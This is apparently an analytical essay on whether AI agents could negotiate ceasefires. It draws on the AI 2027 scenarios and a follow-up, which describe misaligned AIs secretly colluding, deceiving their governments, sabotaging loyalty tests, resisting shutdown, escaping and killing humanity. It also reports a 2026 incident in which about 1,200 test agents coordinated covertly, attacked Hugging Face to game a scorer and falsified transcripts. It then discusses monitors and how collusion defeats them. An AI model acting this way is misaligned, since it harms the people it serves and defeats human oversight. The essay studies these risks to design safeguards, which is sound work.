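In the race ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, is also misaligned. It recognises what Agent-5 is doing, and the two agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Agent-5 then convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, and the Chinese systems make the same argument about America in Beijing. By 2029 both countries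 are heavily armed, and they agree to a treaty ending the arms race that the AIs helped create. At the AIs' suggestion, both sides replace their systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which the governments believe will want both countries to flourish. But it inherits the goals of the two AIs, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

The slowdown ending is more useful for thinking about a ceasefire, because only one of the agents is disloyal. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds more transparent systems, ending with Safer-4, which is loyal. At a summit in June 2028, both delegations take advice from their AIs. A month later DeepCent-2 goes behind Beijing's back and tells Safer-4 that it doesn't care about China at all. In *AI 2027* the two quickly settle on these terms:

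- Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space, because its side is stronger, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest.
- DeepCent-2 leaves Earth to Safer-4. It will even accept the overthrow of China's government for an extra few percent of the resources.
- A decoy peace treaty gives both countries practically everything they want.
- Consensus-1 enforces the public treaty and the secret one, and no later order or retraining can override this.

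Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the peace treaty. Both governments approve the treaty and start replacing their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. The risk of war falls, but around 2030 China's own AI systems help bring down its government.

The deal in *AI 2027* serves DeepCent-2 and the committee that controls Safer-4, a group of ten to twenty technology executives and officials that includes the President. The scenario leaves open whether the committee ever gives up that power.

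### Three AIs and a larger price

A follow-up, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), assumes instead that OpenBrain has close American rivals and that Agent-4 resists being shut down. Agent-4 escapes, offers its services to governments that fear American dominance, and works secretly with the Chinese system, here called Deep-2. After an Iranian drone attack on an American company's data centre, Agent-4 and Deep-2 contact Elara-3, the loyal American system. They threaten to use the weapons they have gathered unless Elara-3 agrees to divide space with them. Deep-2 gets 50%, Agent-4 25%, and Elara-3 keeps 25% for the United States and its allies.

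Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose a war, and they put their own chance of taking over the world at only 10%. They can still ask for more than their strength justifies because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause. An agent that cares about its people is therefore in a weaker bargaining position than one that does not. Similarly, in the earlier bargaining example, if B's losses from fighting rise from 10 to 30, the most it will concede rises from 70 to 90.

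The three bargains differ in who knows about them:

| Version | Public agreement | Private agreement | Governments that know | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race ending | End of the arms build-up, with one AI serving both countries | A successor that serves the two AIs | None | Nearly everyone |
| Slowdown ending | Peace treaty | Division of space, with China's government expendable | United States | China's government |
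| Follow-up | Limits on AI development | Three-way division of space | United States | Other governments, and humanity's claim to three-quarters of space |

Kokotajlo commented that the events in the follow-up felt a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic. He thought the United States might have kept racing and won, or a world war might have broken out. In a comment published with the AI Futures Project scenario, a reader objected that humans would no longer be in charge by the time Consensus-1 was enforcing anything. In 2025, the programmer Vitalik Buterin criticised *AI 2027* for letting the leading AI grow enormously powerful while everyone else's defences hardly improve. If he is right, a secret bargain would be harder to hide and carry out, because other people would have capable AI systems too.

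*AI 2040: Plan A*, from the team behind *AI 2027*, describes an outcome the team would prefer. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the United States and China agree in this scenario to a verified ban on runaway AI development, so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a similar recommendation for a "verified slowdown". Under such a plan, governments would reach an agreement before their AI systems were capable enough to negotiate one for them.

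### How a jointly built successor would work

Consensus-1 is meant to solve the commitment problem. The two sides first design an AI that will carry out their compromise, then replace their own systems with it step by step while each monitors the other. *AI 2027* claims that this removes the need for trust, because a side that backs out halfway would have to fight part of its own infrastructure.

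Suppose A and B each have computing power of 100 and have both replaced 30% of it. If A breaks the deal, it controls 70 and faces its own 30 plus B's 100. If they had both replaced 50%, A would control 50 and face 150. Cheating therefore becomes less attractive every week, unlike in an ordinary pause, where a side can rearm.

The protection is weaker when one side starts far ahead. At one point in the story, OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's computing power. If military strength were proportional to computing power, the United States would have 500 units and China 100. With 30% of the chips replaced, an American government that broke the deal would control 350 units and face 250 (the 150 replaced plus China's 100), so it could still expect to win. The two sides would be equal only at 40%, with 300 each. Until then, China would have to rely on American restraint. Replacing the most important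 chips first, as Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest, would shorten this period but not remove it.

The method is also slow. Replacement takes several months in the slowdown ending. In the follow-up, the AIs need nearly a year to make enough chips, and meanwhile governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, which inspectors can check by looking. A successor might therefore protect a long settlement, but two armies would first need another way to stop shooting.

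Its main weakness is that it replaces two parties that distrust each other with a single one that both must trust. Both countries then have to rely on whoever can check the design. In *AI 2027*, only the AIs understand the design well enough to do that, and at least one of them is lying. Attestation would not help, because it would confirm that every chip was running the agreed file, and that file contains the secret treaty. Better monitoring would bind both countries more firmly to terms that at least one of them had never seen.

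Merging the two systems also removes a check, since each previously had a rival with some reason to watch it. Because Consensus-1 cannot accept new orders, its principals cannot correct a mistake in it. Kokotajlo and his co-authors acknowledge that no one can yet design a successor that reliably follows a treaty. A far more modest version would be a short, readable program that holds fire in one sector until a set hour.

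### About 1,200 agents and a message board

An incident in July 2026 provides real evidence of unsanctioned coordination. Agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found over six days at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

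OpenAI meant its agents to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, so these agents shared an interest in getting the automated scorer to pass them anyway. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

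The cooperation was well organised. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message. One agent came to coordinate much of the work and, while active, sent about 10% of all assignments. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Duclaux and colleagues cite this as behaviour that looks irrational for the individual agent and that ordinary game theory would not predict. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and refused to take part, as shown in an excerpt in a forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

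The investigation missed a small part of the communication, and the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the records. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say they noted every removal that mattered to their conclusions.

The incident shows that agents can find each other without permission, divide up work and pursue a goal their developer would have rejected. It also suggests that a badly set task can be enough to cause this, without a grand ambition like DeepCent-2's. It does not show that agents of warring states would collude, because they would have different developers and opposing instructions. These agents came from one developer, were working on the same benchmark and gained nothing from each other's failure.

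Two ceasefire agents could acquire a shared goal if each government scores its agent on whether it reaches an agreement and whether the agreement lasts. Both agents would then score better when a deal appears to be working, so they might sign vague terms or both classify a real attack as a malfunction. Governments could reduce this danger by scoring the agents on what happens on the ground, as reported by observers that neither agent controls.

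### Would enemy agents expose each other?

Some researchers worry that whatever lets agents trust each other also lets them collude. Duclaux and colleagues found that their programs cooperated more when they could see more of each other. They point out that some methods for controlling AI depend on agents challenging or monitoring one another. These methods fail if the agents cooperate instead. But a ceasefire requires each agent to learn enough about the other to rely on it.

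The opposing argument is that agents with conflicting goals have good reason to expose each other. Suppose two agents have made a secret deal and face the payoffs of Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma, where keeping quiet corresponds to holding fire and reporting the deal corresponds to attacking. If they meet only once, each does best by reporting.

But the mechanisms that can sustain a truce can also sustain a secret deal between the agents. Agents that expect to meet again can punish an informer, and programs that can read each other can each stay silent only if the other will. If each agent gets 3 when both stay silent and a lone informer gets 5, raising the lone informer's reward to 20 would not break a deal between readable programs. Each would see if the other planned to report and would report too, so neither could collect the reward. Giving each agent 4 even when both report would break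 the deal, because 4 is more than they get from silence. Such rewards work only if the agents want something their governments can give them.

The slowdown ending suggests another difficulty, which is that a government may be unable to verify a warning that its own AI is disloyal. Safer-4 suspects that DeepCent-2 is disloyal, and American diplomats warn their Chinese counterparts. China's leaders suspect a trick, as they would whether or not the warning was true. They use their own older models to run tests that Safer-4 designed, and the tests clear DeepCent-2, perhaps because it sabotaged them. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that lie detectors do not help because China would not trust American ones and its own AI might have rigged the Chinese ones.

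Once DeepCent-2 offers to betray its government, a loyal Safer-4 does better to accept the offer than to expose it, because a traitor is more useful to Safer-4's side while the enemy still trusts it. Conflicting goals between agents may therefore protect side A from side B's agent without protecting side B from its own agent.

In the follow-up, the US government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other for misalignment. Elara-3 grows more confident that Agent-4 is disloyal, but Agent-4 casts enough suspicion on Elara-3 to leave the human scientists unsure. The mutual accusations prove nothing but are still useful, because the President concludes that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned and shuts it down.

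No one has tested whether agents negotiating for real enemies would collude or expose each other. One large incident supports the worry about collusion, but the agents involved wanted the same thing. Whether rival agents would expose each other depends on what they privately want, and their governments may have no reliable way to find that out.

### What the safeguards cost

The simplest protection is a narrow mandate. DeepCent-2 could betray China because it ran data-centre security, advised the government and had a place in the armed forces. An agent that can change only the sector, start time and end time of a pause has much less to trade away. It can act at full speed within those limits but has to consult its government about anything else.

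Instructions alone are not enough to keep an agent within its mandate. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. The software that blocks unauthorised offers would also have to close any other channel, and the agent should not help write that software or design its own successor.

Human ratification adds a delay. If a ceasefire order needs 40 minutes to reach the last unit, a 20-minute review extends the fighting from 40 minutes to an hour. That may be acceptable for a two-day pause, but not for stopping an exchange of fire between drones that will be over in seconds. In those cases, governments could use the automatic 15-minute stop and have officials decide only whether to extend it.

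Approval protects a government only if its officials understand what they are approving. In *AI 2027*, both governments ratify the treaty on the advice of the systems that wrote it. Officials can check a one-page ceasefire with a map and a clock, but they could not check the design of Consensus-1, the AI that the treaty called for. A sensible rule would be to reject any term that officials cannot explain without the agent's help.

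Readable transcripts would let people look for side deals. They have to be in ordinary language, and a machine outside the agents' control should record them. In the Hugging Face investigation, about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained falsified passages, though all the falsification they saw was small in scale. Reading them all could also take too long. At 30 seconds per message, one person would need about 73 eight-hour days to read 70,000 messages. Limiting each side to a few dozen messages would make human reading possible, but it would also make bargaining slower and cruder.

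An agent could also hide an offer in innocent wording, as Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine DeepCent-2 doing in public documents. Fixed message forms leave less room for this. Transcripts also create a secrecy risk, since any spy who obtained a full record of an agent's reasoning would learn its government's minimum terms. A government could keep the reasoning to itself and share only the messages with the enemy. If both governments then compared their copies of the messages, neither agent could misreport to its own side what it had said on the official channel. In the slowdown ending, though, Washington gained from Beijing's ignorance, so it would not have wanted to compare copies.

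Using different models on each side makes it less likely that both agents share a hidden goal or the same blind spots. This isn't guaranteed, since the agents in OpenAI's test ran on several models, although all came from one company. Different models are also more likely to misread each other, and the two sides can't use the simple method of checking that they are running identical programs. A government could add a second model from another developer to monitor its own agent. In the race ending, OpenBrain uses older models as monitors, but most are too weak to follow what Agent-5 is doing, and the most capable one, Agent-4, is on Agent-5's side. A monitor strong enough to follow the negotiation needs access to much the same secrets as the negotiator, so the government has to trust a second system with them.
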